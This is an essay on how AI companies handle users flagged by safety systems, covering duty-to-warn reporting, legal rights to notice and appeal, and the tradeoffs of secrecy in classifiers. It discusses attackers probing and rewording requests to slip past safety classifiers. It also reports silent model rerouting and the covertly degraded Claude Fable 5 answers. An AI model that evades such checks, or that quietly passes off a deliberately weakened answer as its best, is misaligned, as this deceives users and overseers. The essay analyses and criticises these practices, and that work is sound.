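The usual model for a duty to warn is the one many US states impose on therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or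 should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Other states permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it.

The comparison has some merit, because people tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a therapist, and the company has a complete written record. But the court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge such threats, and can respond with more frequent sessions or a hospital stay. OpenAI's reviewers were reading text from a stranger, and the company's usual sanction, a ban, ends its contact with the user.

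Another difference is that a therapist may face this decision a few times in a career, while a company with hundreds of millions of users could face it every day. California has also limited therapists' duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Nothing public about the Tumbler Ridge chats suggests that the user named one, so even a therapist might not have had a legal duty to act on them.

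Poddar's case also shows that telling the police may not be enough, since the campus police knew about him. And a duty to warn might backfire. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists. A single study of state statistics can't settle this, but the risk may be greater with chatbots, since people can stop using a chatbot even more easily than they can leave a therapist.

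The plaintiffs in British Columbia and California may not need the comparison. If they can show that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, as the suit filed in March alleges, OpenAI would be responsible for what its own product did, whether or not it also had a duty to warn.

### Suicide and self-harm

When the person in danger is the user, the company can offer help directly and has less reason to involve the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Another reason for reluctance is that a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who became convinced that his chatbot companion had been "killed". He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and the police shot him. His father had called them, but a referral from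 an AI company could lead to the same kind of encounter.

People who expect a police visit may also stop talking about suicide to anyone, including a chatbot that could point them to help. Suicidal intent is hard to predict, so it makes sense to start with responses that do little harm when they are wrong. Crisis lines already do this by having a trained person talk to the caller first. The US 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve the emergency services.

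Never telling anyone is hard to defend when a 14-year-old has named a method and a time for suicide. Seven families have sued OpenAI, and their lawyers say ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI now involves parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's, an option since September 2025. A small team of trained reviewers contacts them by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but said it preferred those to silence.

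Alerting a teenager's parents is probably the right choice in most families, since a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation, but in some it could be dangerous. A teenager may be in despair because a parent beats her, or because she is gay and her parents would throw her out if they knew. A reviewer should look for the cause of the distress before sending the alert. If the parent seems to be the cause, a crisis line or a child protection agency is a better choice.

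The alerts also miss every teenager without a linked account. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any user under 18 with suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

For adults, the closest equivalent is a trusted contact, a friend or relative whom the user names in advance. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering an opt-in feature of this kind for severe cases. An alert is much less intrusive when the user has already agreed to it. But the people at greatest risk may have nobody to name. A contact chosen three years ago may also now be an estranged ex-partner, so the service should ask users to confirm their choice from time to time. The alert can simply tell the contact that it would be good to call today and where to get advice, without sharing the conversation.

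### How low the threshold should be

The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are the obvious argument for reporting more. The company had information that nobody else had, and some of its staff wanted to pass it on.

Each time reviewers lower their standard for reporting a threat, they add more false reports than the time before. In the invented service from the previous section, reviewers pass on 8.1 real threats and about 20 false ones a day. Suppose they start passing on 95% of the real threats they see instead of 90%, but also 10% of the false ones instead of 2%. The police would then get about 0.45 more real threats a day and 80 more false ones, or nearly 180 extra false reports for every extra real one. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is common because reviewers already report the cases that are easiest to recognise.

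A company can avoid some of this by checking for more context before it decides, such as whether the user has a second account. It can also contact a local police station or a mental health team, which can follow up on a worrying message that doesn't justify sending armed officers, provided the company is frank about how uncertain it is.

The privacy objection is that nobody should have to worry about the police when using what feels like a diary. Geist argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chat with an AI is more like a search query or a text message than a public post. When Canada proposed compulsory monitoring and rapid reporting for social media in 2021, critics warned that companies would report too much, and the government's next bill exempted private messages. Bill C-34 keeps that exemption for social media but has no equivalent for chatbots.

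EFF, a digital rights group, says people may stop asking chatbots how to escape an abusive relationship or stay safe at a protest if they fear exposure. It wants the police to need a warrant to read chats. When a service refers a chat to the police, the police can read it without a warrant.

A company that runs software over the messages of hundreds of millions of strangers is in a different position from a friend who receives a death threat. This weakens the argument that the company should be able to go to the police without a warrant because the friend can.

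Reporting may also drive people to services that cannot report them. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' conversations with its AI, and Christakis notes that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. People can also run a model on their own computer. I expect careful attackers to do so anyway, but not all attackers are careful. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her.

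The policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* supports regulating chatbots but cautions against putting police reporting first, because that neglects companies' design decisions. A company has far more direct control over whether its chatbot helps to plan an attack than over what the police do with a report.

Companies will probably report more even if no law requires it. A company that doesn't report a user before a shooting may face dozens of lawsuits, while the worst consequence so far of sending the police to the home of someone who was joking has been some bad press. This makes it more important that the criteria also protect the people being reported.

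A sensible standard would be to report a user when trained reviewers who have read the surrounding conversation believe he seriously intends to kill or badly injure someone, even if he hasn't given a date. The company would decide whom to call, and how quickly, based on how imminent the threat is. Managers who overrule reviewers who want to report should have to write down their reasons, and someone outside the chain of command should read them. The company should give the police the original text of the relevant messages and state plainly what it doesn't know.

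### Whether to tell the reported user

If the threat may be real, the company should not tell the user about the alert before the police have had a chance to act. EFF asks companies to notify users before complying with a legal demand for their data, so that they can challenge it in court. Advance notice works for an ordinary demand, but in an emergency it could give an attacker time to act or hide a weapon.

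If the police read a report and decide to do nothing, the user may never learn of it, even though his name may stay in their files. The woman in Florida and the man in Strasbourg must have realized that someone had reported them, because officers came to arrest them. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies, with no time limit, from telling users about a report to the police. Its chatbot provisions neither forbid companies from telling the user nor require them to.

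US wiretap law offers a better model. The people named in a wiretap order must normally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones it for good cause. A chatbot company could tell a reported user after 90 days, unless the police ask in writing for more time or a law against tipping off applies. The notice should give the date of the report, the agency that received it and the messages the company handed over, so that an innocent person can ask the police to correct their records.

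When a service alerts a parent or trusted contact, it seldom has a reason to delay telling the user. It should explain the alerts when the user sets up the link, and tell the user when it sends one. The alert is supposed to start a conversation, which will go better if the teenager doesn't first hear about the alert from a frightened parent.

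## Telling the user: notice, reasons and appeal

Most flags lead the company to refuse a request, switch the model or close an account, not to call the police or a parent. The company then has to decide how much to explain to the user. Social media companies faced this decision first, when they began removing millions of posts, and AI companies have inherited the rules developed for social media.

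### Rules from social media

In 2018 a group of digital rights organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code for companies that remove posts or suspend accounts. It asked companies to publish figures on removals, notify each affected user and offer an appeal. A notice had to identify the post, name the specific rule it broke and explain how the company had found it, for instance through an automated check or a complaint. Someone who was not involved in the original decision had to hear the appeal, and the user could submit new information. A 2021 revision allowed exceptions to notice, such as for spam, phishing and malware, if companies set them out in their rules.

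The EU turned much of this into law with the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 17 requires a hosting service to send users a statement of reasons when it restricts content they provided, or suspends or closes their accounts, because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms.

| What the statement must contain | What this would mean for a closed chatbot account |
|---|---|
| The measure and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | Whether the closure is permanent and applies everywhere |
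| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Which conversations, on which dates, and what seemed wrong with them |
| Any use of automated tools | Whether a classifier found the conversations or made the decision |
| The law or contract term, and why the content breaks it | The clause of the usage policy, with an explanation |
| How to challenge the decision | The appeal form, any outside dispute body and the courts |

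The statement is due by the time the restriction starts, and must be specific enough for the user to make a proper appeal. "We closed your account for violating our policies" would not be enough.

The exceptions are narrow. A company need not send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material sent in bulk. Article 17 also doesn't apply when the company acts on an order from a court or other authority. A separate article covers notice in those cases and lets the authority choose the timing. There is no general exception for suspected attackers, but the company only has to give the facts as precisely as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which is much less than explaining how its detection works.

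Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Small firms are exempt. Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse its mistakes promptly, and it can't leave complaints entirely to automated tools. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, usually free or for a small fee. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but a platform that loses must pay the body's fees.

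### Whether these rules reach a private chat

It is still unsettled whether a saved chat history makes a chatbot a hosting service. If it does, Article 17 would cover the closure of an account. It fits a refusal less well, because the article is about information the user provided, and a refusal mostly withholds text the model would have written. A user could argue that a refusal suspends part of the service because of her prompt, and the article also covers such suspensions.

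But Article 17 applies only when the company believes that the content is illegal or breaks its terms. A company that blocks a question as a precaution can say that it has made no such judgement. OpenAI takes this position in its notices about extra checks. Oddly, this gives a user who is only weakly suspected less legal claim to an explanation than a user the company accuses of breaking the law or its terms.

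Articles 20 and 21 don't apply to a private chat, because the company shows it to nobody else. They could apply when a user publishes something through the service, such as a customised chatbot in a public directory.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the risks its service poses to users' fundamental rights.

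The designation does not by itself entitle flagged users to reasons or an appeal, because Articles 17, 20 and 21 bind hosting services and platforms, and a search engine is not automatically either. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) also point out that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", because the chat function does not necessarily search the web. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, who are only some of its users there, so the chat function may or may not ever be designated in its own right. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. If they are right, OpenAI might have to consider how often it wrongly cuts users off, and independent auditors could question its findings. That might improve notices overall, but it wouldn't give any individual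 user a right to one.

There is some reason to require less notice, explanation and opportunity to appeal from chatbot companies than from social networks, because deleting a post silences someone in public, while a person whose question a chatbot refuses can still speak freely and look for the answer elsewhere. But people can check whether their posts have been deleted, and someone who receives a worse answer from a weaker model has no other answer to compare it with.

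### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits private chats better, because it covers personal data whether or not anyone publishes it. Article 15 lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and for the recipients of that data. A flag on a user's account is data about her, so she could use this right to find out about a human review or a report that had no visible effect. If she used another firm's app, she would normally have to ask that firm.

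The company usually has a month to answer, by which time a one-week suspension would be over. It can also withhold information to protect other people's rights, including trade secrets, and national law may restrict access during a criminal investigation. The main weakness is that users have to ask, and few people ask about a flag they have no reason to suspect.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account that a freelance programmer uses every day might meet that threshold, but one refused question almost certainly would not. A company can still automate such decisions if they are necessary for its contract with the user, but it must then let her explain her side to a human and contest the result.

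A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A classifier score could count as a decision too if reviewers approve nearly everything the classifier flags. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Many probably belonged to spammers, but it is hard to see how staff could have reviewed more than a small fraction of them.

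When Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles the user to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The Court of Justice held in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the company must explain, in a way the user can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see. A company that doesn't want to reveal how its classifier works could use the same procedure.

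In 2024, Amsterdam's district court applied both laws to a hidden restriction. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material. The court held that X's vague explanations breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. In a separate ruling under the GDPR, it found that the restriction was an automated decision with a significant effect on him, because he used the account for his work. If a company moved a programmer to a weaker model for weeks without telling them, the programmer could make a similar argument under the GDPR, though no court is bound to accept it.

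### Whether explanations work

Much of the evidence for explaining decisions comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can remove posts from the communities they run. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Reddit doesn't notify users automatically, and 41.8% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them. In written comments, 37% complained that the reason was unclear.

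Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair (standardised coefficient 0.384) and very slightly more likely to say they would post again (0.088). The explanation helped more if it contained something they didn't know. It made no significant difference whether they thought a person or a bot had written it.

The survey can't establish that the explanations caused the better opinions, since communities that explain removals may also have more patient moderators. Jhaver and colleagues also didn't check whether the removals were correct, so an explanation that led people to accept a mistaken removal would have counted as a success.

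Studies of behaviour have produced similar results. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have another post removed. Explanations from bots did as well as those from people. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a newer study of about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts, in which users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially when moderators had explained it.

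Some of the benefit of explaining removals on Reddit comes from other people reading the explanations. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), a study of 85.5 million posts, found that seeing why someone else's post was removed changed observers' behaviour. A private chat has no observers, so AI companies would have to publish examples of what they block to get the same effect.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were most likely to keep posting within the rules after a message from a bot, and most likely to cut back sharply on posting after a message from an account that moderators share. Bots may have handled violations that were easier to fix, such as a wrongly formatted title. Long explanations reduced resistance to routine removals but could backfire when the violation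 was serious.

Zhou and colleagues drew their cases from messages that moderators had sent, so they compared explanations with each other, not with sending no message. Only 33 of the 480 wording effects they tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so designing a notice around any one of them would be a mistake. Still, a company explaining a ban for violent threats has some reason to keep the explanation short.

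Experiments on AI refusals are fewer and more artificial. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to play users with innocent or harmful motives and collected 3,840 ratings of a chatbot's responses. People disliked flat refusals most and rated refusals with an explanation somewhat better, especially on transparency. The most popular kind of refusal was "partial compliance", a vague, general answer with no sign that the chatbot was holding something back. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

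Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it is a very poor form of notice. Users may like it partly because they don't realise that the chatbot has refused. An engineer who mistakes a deliberately vague answer about server security for a complete one could leave a server exposed. The chatbot could give the same answer and add that it has left out some details. This would probably be a little less popular, but the engineer would know to look elsewhere.

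Explanations may also help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, of which an AI system refused to answer none, two or four. When refusals were rare, giving a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When they were frequent, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI refused because its information was insufficient or conflicting, so people might react differently to a safety refusal. If they react the same way, a biology student whose questions keep triggering flags would benefit more from a better classifier than from a good explanation.

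The participants were also happier with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to what users need to know. The law requires explanations mainly to help wrongly flagged people get the decision reversed, but none of these studies measured whether explanations had that effect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

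When OpenAI blocks an answer after an extra safety check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". A user who disagrees can click a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI says this doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. If the checks keep blocking legitimate work, the user can write to OpenAI support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. That is a lot to ask of someone who has seen only a five-word message, especially since OpenAI's own systems produced the block.

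OpenAI distinguishes between account warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. A warning doesn't restrict the account by itself, but further violations can lead to closure. OpenAI tells users to check the notification email for the reason and the next steps. The email contains an appeal link, and a user who has received several decisions must use the link for the one they want reviewed. Users can also appeal warnings and closures through online forms, which help if they can't get into their email.

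OpenAI asks people who appeal to explain why the decision was a mistake and to give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access. Both are much easier if the notice describes what happened and when.

Anthropic's users can contest a warning by email and a ban through a form, which they reach by logging in to the banned account. They can download their data from the same screen, which can help with an appeal because a user who doesn't know what went wrong can look for it in her past conversations. But Anthropic may restrict the download depending on the violation, so users accused of the most serious violations may have the least material for an appeal. An employee whose organisation Anthropic has put on hold can also request a review, even if her own account is in good standing.

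Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are slower than usual and sets no deadline. The Santa Clara Principles require that someone not involved in the original decision review the appeal, but neither company's help page promises this. These details matter because a little over one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026.

### GPT-4o in September 2025

In late September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*, OpenAI was sending messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, apparently a version of GPT-5. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, confirmed the switching and said that it was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Users couldn't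 turn the switching off.

OpenAI had a decent reason for switching models, since it wanted flagged conversations handled by a model designed for them. It had also mentioned the plan publicly beforehand. But few users read company announcements, and a user has to suspect a switch before thinking to ask about it. Because OpenAI switched models one message at a time, the user's question might go back to GPT-4o, which could truthfully say it was GPT-4o and so mislead the user about which model wrote the previous reply.

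The usual security argument against telling users hardly applies here, because these users were sad, angry or lonely, and OpenAI had little to fear from alerting them. A better objection is that announcing that a safety system had flagged the message would be tactless, and might embarrass someone who had just confided something painful. But OpenAI could have shown the model's name in small type under each reply, with a link to a general explanation. That would have given curious users the facts without interrupting anyone else.

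### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI repeated the mistake a few months later with Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2 instead. It acknowledged that its classifiers could also flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Most versions of Codex showed no notice at first. Developers who used the API could find the model's name by checking their request logs. Others might have found the new model worse than they expected and blamed OpenAI's marketing or their own instructions.

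OpenAI asked users to report wrong switches through a feedback command in Codex. Users who didn't know about a switch couldn't report it, so the missing notices also meant that OpenAI received fewer of the corrections it needed to improve its classifiers.

Users could get the better model back by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access. That is reasonable to ask of someone who wants help with risky security work, but strange to ask of a web designer whom a classifier has mistaken for a hacker. OpenAI accepted that the programme wouldn't suit everyone.

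The missing notices were due within days, so the problem was partly poor timing. Leaving a fallback off in each app until that app can label the answers would avoid this. OpenAI appears to have learned from the episode. When an extra check in Codex causes a delay, users can now choose to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. Anthropic, meanwhile, deliberately hid some safeguards from users when it launched Claude Fable 5.

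A user can receive a notice and still not learn what triggered it. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the Codex user horiyuko157 complained about a warning he received after what he described as ordinary web design. He wanted to know which request had caused it, which policy he had supposedly broken and whether a person could review it. A reply signed "Mark G." suggested that a web-page editor he had built might have resembled misuse to an automated system. It directed him to the appeal form but added that "detailed detection information may not always be available". His account is unverified, and he may have left something out. But if the email was as vague as he says, an innocent user could do little more than guess what to address in an appeal.

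### Two notices to the same engineer

Suppose that a security engineer at a hospital uses an AI coding assistant to write a script. The script is meant to find servers that still lack an important security update, and the hospital has authorised the work. A classifier flags three of his requests as possible preparation for a break-in, and the service has an older model answer them. The next morning he receives this invented email:

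> We have detected activity on your account that may constitute cyber abuse, which our Usage Policies prohibit. Further violations may lead to the suspension or closure of your account. If you believe this is a mistake, you can submit an appeal.

The engineer can't tell which of several hundred requests was flagged. Someone may have stolen his password, but he has no date or time to check against his movements. He can appeal, but only by describing his job in general terms and hoping this covers whatever the classifier found. He may decide it is safer to stop using the assistant for security work, which would be bad for the hospital.

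Worst of all, the email doesn't mention the older model. If that model's script misses two servers, the user may tell his manager that every machine is up to date.

A better email would read:

> On 3 March, between 14:05 and 14:40 UTC, an automated check flagged three requests in your project "patch-audit" as possible preparation for breaking into computers without permission (Usage Policy, section 4). No staff member has reviewed them, and we have not concluded that you broke our rules. An older model answered these requests, and we have labelled its answers in your history. It will also answer your other cybersecurity requests until 10 March. Nothing else on your account has changed. If you had permission to test these computers, you can reply with a brief explanation of the work, without passwords or confidential details. A staff member will read your reply and answer within two working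 days. If you did not send these requests, we recommend changing your password and letting us know. We have not told your employer or anyone else outside the company about this flag. We do not disclose exactly what triggers our checks.

With this email, the engineer can open the three requests and confirm they are his. He can check the script by hand, or rewrite it with another tool, before anyone relies on it. In his appeal, he can address the actual suspicion and include a letter from the hospital to prove he had permission. If the appeal fails, he knows he has to manage without the better model until 10 March. He also knows he doesn't have to explain himself to his manager, though he may want to.

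The email contains everything that Article 17 would require except a line about any outside dispute body and the courts. It also says that nobody has reviewed the flag and lists who else knows, neither of which the article requires. The first keeps him from mistaking a suspicion for a verdict, and both take the company almost no effort to add.

A real attacker would learn from this email that the service had noticed him, when, and on what general subject, but not which words to change. He could have worked out much of this from the labels on the answers.

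No company could send such an email for every flag, and users would soon stop reading them if it did. When a classifier blocks or reroutes one request, a label on the answer is enough, with a link to the date, the category and a way to object. The full email is for warnings, suspensions, bans and any fallback that lasts beyond a single request. These are rarer, and users can lose a week's work or an account with years of conversations because of them.

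## What to withhold from users who may be attackers

A criminal who asked the same coding assistant for the same script would trigger the same flag and get the same email as the hospital engineer. The company can't send a helpful email to the engineer and a vague one to the criminal, because it doesn't know which is which. The same notice therefore informs both honest users and attackers, and the share who are attackers depends on how often the flag is right.

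A notice can help an attacker in two ways. It can reveal that he has been detected, so that he destroys evidence, changes accounts or acts sooner. It can also reveal what the safety system flags, so that he can word his next request to just avoid being flagged. Sending many requests to find out what gets flagged is called probing. The first risk depends mostly on timing, since a notice that would ruin an investigation now may be harmless a few months later. The second depends on how much detail the notice gives, and delaying the notice removes this risk only if the company has changed the classifier by then.

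### Rules that people can game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with unread books. The paper treats the problem as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting people, and the other sees the rule and can change what it measures, but gives up some payoff to do so. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting accepted and will give up anything less than 2 to do it.

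Suppose each book costs 0.02, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. A school that wants families who already own at least 100 should therefore require 199. A family with 100 books will buy 99 more for 1.98, while a family with 99 would have to spend the full 2 and won't bother. The school makes no mistakes even though everybody knows its rule, but the deserving families have to buy books they didn't want.

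Attackers who want an answer without being flagged by a safety classifier usually reword their requests. A company that expects this can block a wider range of requests around the dangerous ones, but honest users whose questions fall in that range are then blocked too.

How much a company can safely disclose depends heavily on how hard it is for an attacker to change the input. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change his wording, but if he removes the link to his malware, the message loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when only a little gaming took place and they had badly misjudged how hard it was for spammers to make changes. A company can therefore be fairly open about a rule that targets something an attacker can't give up, such as "We block working code for breaking into other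 people's computers." A list of forbidden words should be kept more private, because an attacker can easily switch to other words.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They acknowledge that secrecy may be necessary in some cases.

Cryptographers reached a similar view much earlier. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system, so that only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "The enemy knows the system", according to Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The security researcher Steve Bellovin, quoted in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, points out that Kerckhoffs said the design should survive a leak and never said to publish everything, although the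 principle is often taken as an argument for doing so.

The comparison with ciphers is limited because a classifier has no key, which its owner could replace in seconds after a leak. The secret is the boundary between what the classifier flags and what it allows. Every decision reveals a little of that boundary, and moving it takes retraining. In a comment on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from a security research centre at Purdue University, the computer scientist Ed Felten adds that one can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key but not a secret design. A company that relies on attackers not knowing how its classifier works therefore can't calculate how much protection this gives it.

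The essay itself defends secrecy up to a point. Its author helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" and thinks people now misuse it. Secrecy shouldn't be the main protection, but it makes an attacker work harder, and the probing he has to do may give him away. That seems right for flags too. Withholding details can give a company time to notice an attack, provided its safeguards would still hold up reasonably well if the details came out.

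Secrecy can also backfire on the company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people must guess a hidden rule from the decisions they see around them. It defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when people respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the classifier would make fewer errors if the company published the rule.

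Secrecy can do a lot of harm even when the guesses are good. A bank might secretly require a score of 600, having set the bar high because it expects good applicants to make an effort to reach it, while applicants believe the bar is 595. Few people would score between 595 and 600 without effort, but everyone who worked to reach the bar has stopped at 595, so the bank rejects them all, including those who would have repaid. In experiments with data on loan requests, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

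Something similar probably happens with AI services. Organised attackers compare notes, while a student working alone can learn only from her own refusals. But the model fits safety flags imperfectly because it counts all errors equally, whereas helping one person to make a pathogen is far worse than refusing one loan. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors. Their work is a good reason to doubt that hiding a rule always helps the company, but it doesn't show which of their rules Anthropic or OpenAI should publish.

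### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried hiding a safeguard from users when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology, but decided to show users nothing when it flagged requests about developing frontier language models.

Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety report. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog within hours. Fable 5 would still answer the request, but less well. Anthropic said it could weaken the answer by altering the prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small part of the model or a small addition to it. The targeted requests included work on AI chip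 design and on software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of traffic, and the effect on most customers was tiny. But the affected organisations were fewer than 0.1% of the total, so if they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share, but a team that builds language models could still have received many weakened answers.

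The reaction was fierce. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model, and found the visible safeguards frustrating but consistent. He asked why Anthropic had no classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for the other subjects.

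Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, complained that people using AI to study cancer would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

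On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and changed the policy. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers using the API would get a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to make one robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so launch quickly "with very few false positives".

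If attackers can see exactly which requests fail, the company has to block a wide range of requests to catch the ones they try next, rather than only the requests it cares about. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives after the change.

A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one, because the user may spend a week on a training method that Fable 5 has secretly degraded and conclude that the method doesn't work. If a hidden safeguard wastes an eight-hour working day for each of 10 innocent users, they lose 80 hours in total, whereas 1,000 innocent users who each lose two minutes to a visible safeguard lose about 33 hours.

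The hidden safeguard also affected people whose answers it never changed, because once Anthropic announced that some answers about AI development would be worse than they looked, nobody in the field could be sure about any of theirs. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own line of work. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Keeping the whole policy secret would have avoided this problem, but it would have risked a much worse scandal if somebody had found out.

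Anthropic also broke the standard it sets for the model. In Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it may not pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best. A company can reasonably follow the same rule and still withhold many details from attackers.

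The case is weaker evidence on whether hiding a safeguard works. Anthropic published no data on whether anyone probed the hidden safeguard during the short time it was in use, or on how many more false positives the visible one produced. The argument about probing also applies to biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attacker could do more immediate harm, yet Anthropic made those safeguards visible from the start. Anthropic said it hid this one mainly because a good visible safeguard would have taken longer to build.

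The extra time needed may have been short. By September, AI development was one of the categories in which Anthropic reported few false positives, and it now uses a visible safeguard of the same kind on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic evidently no longer thought it had to choose between visibility and precision.

The reversal also did not settle whether the restriction was fair. Anthropic kept it, partly for national security reasons. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips, for example. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that hiding it was the serious mistake.

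### Designs between silence and full reasons

A company has several options between saying nothing and explaining everything, and it can combine some of them. For instance, it could tell everyone the category of the flag and give verified users more detail.

| Design | What the honest user loses | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
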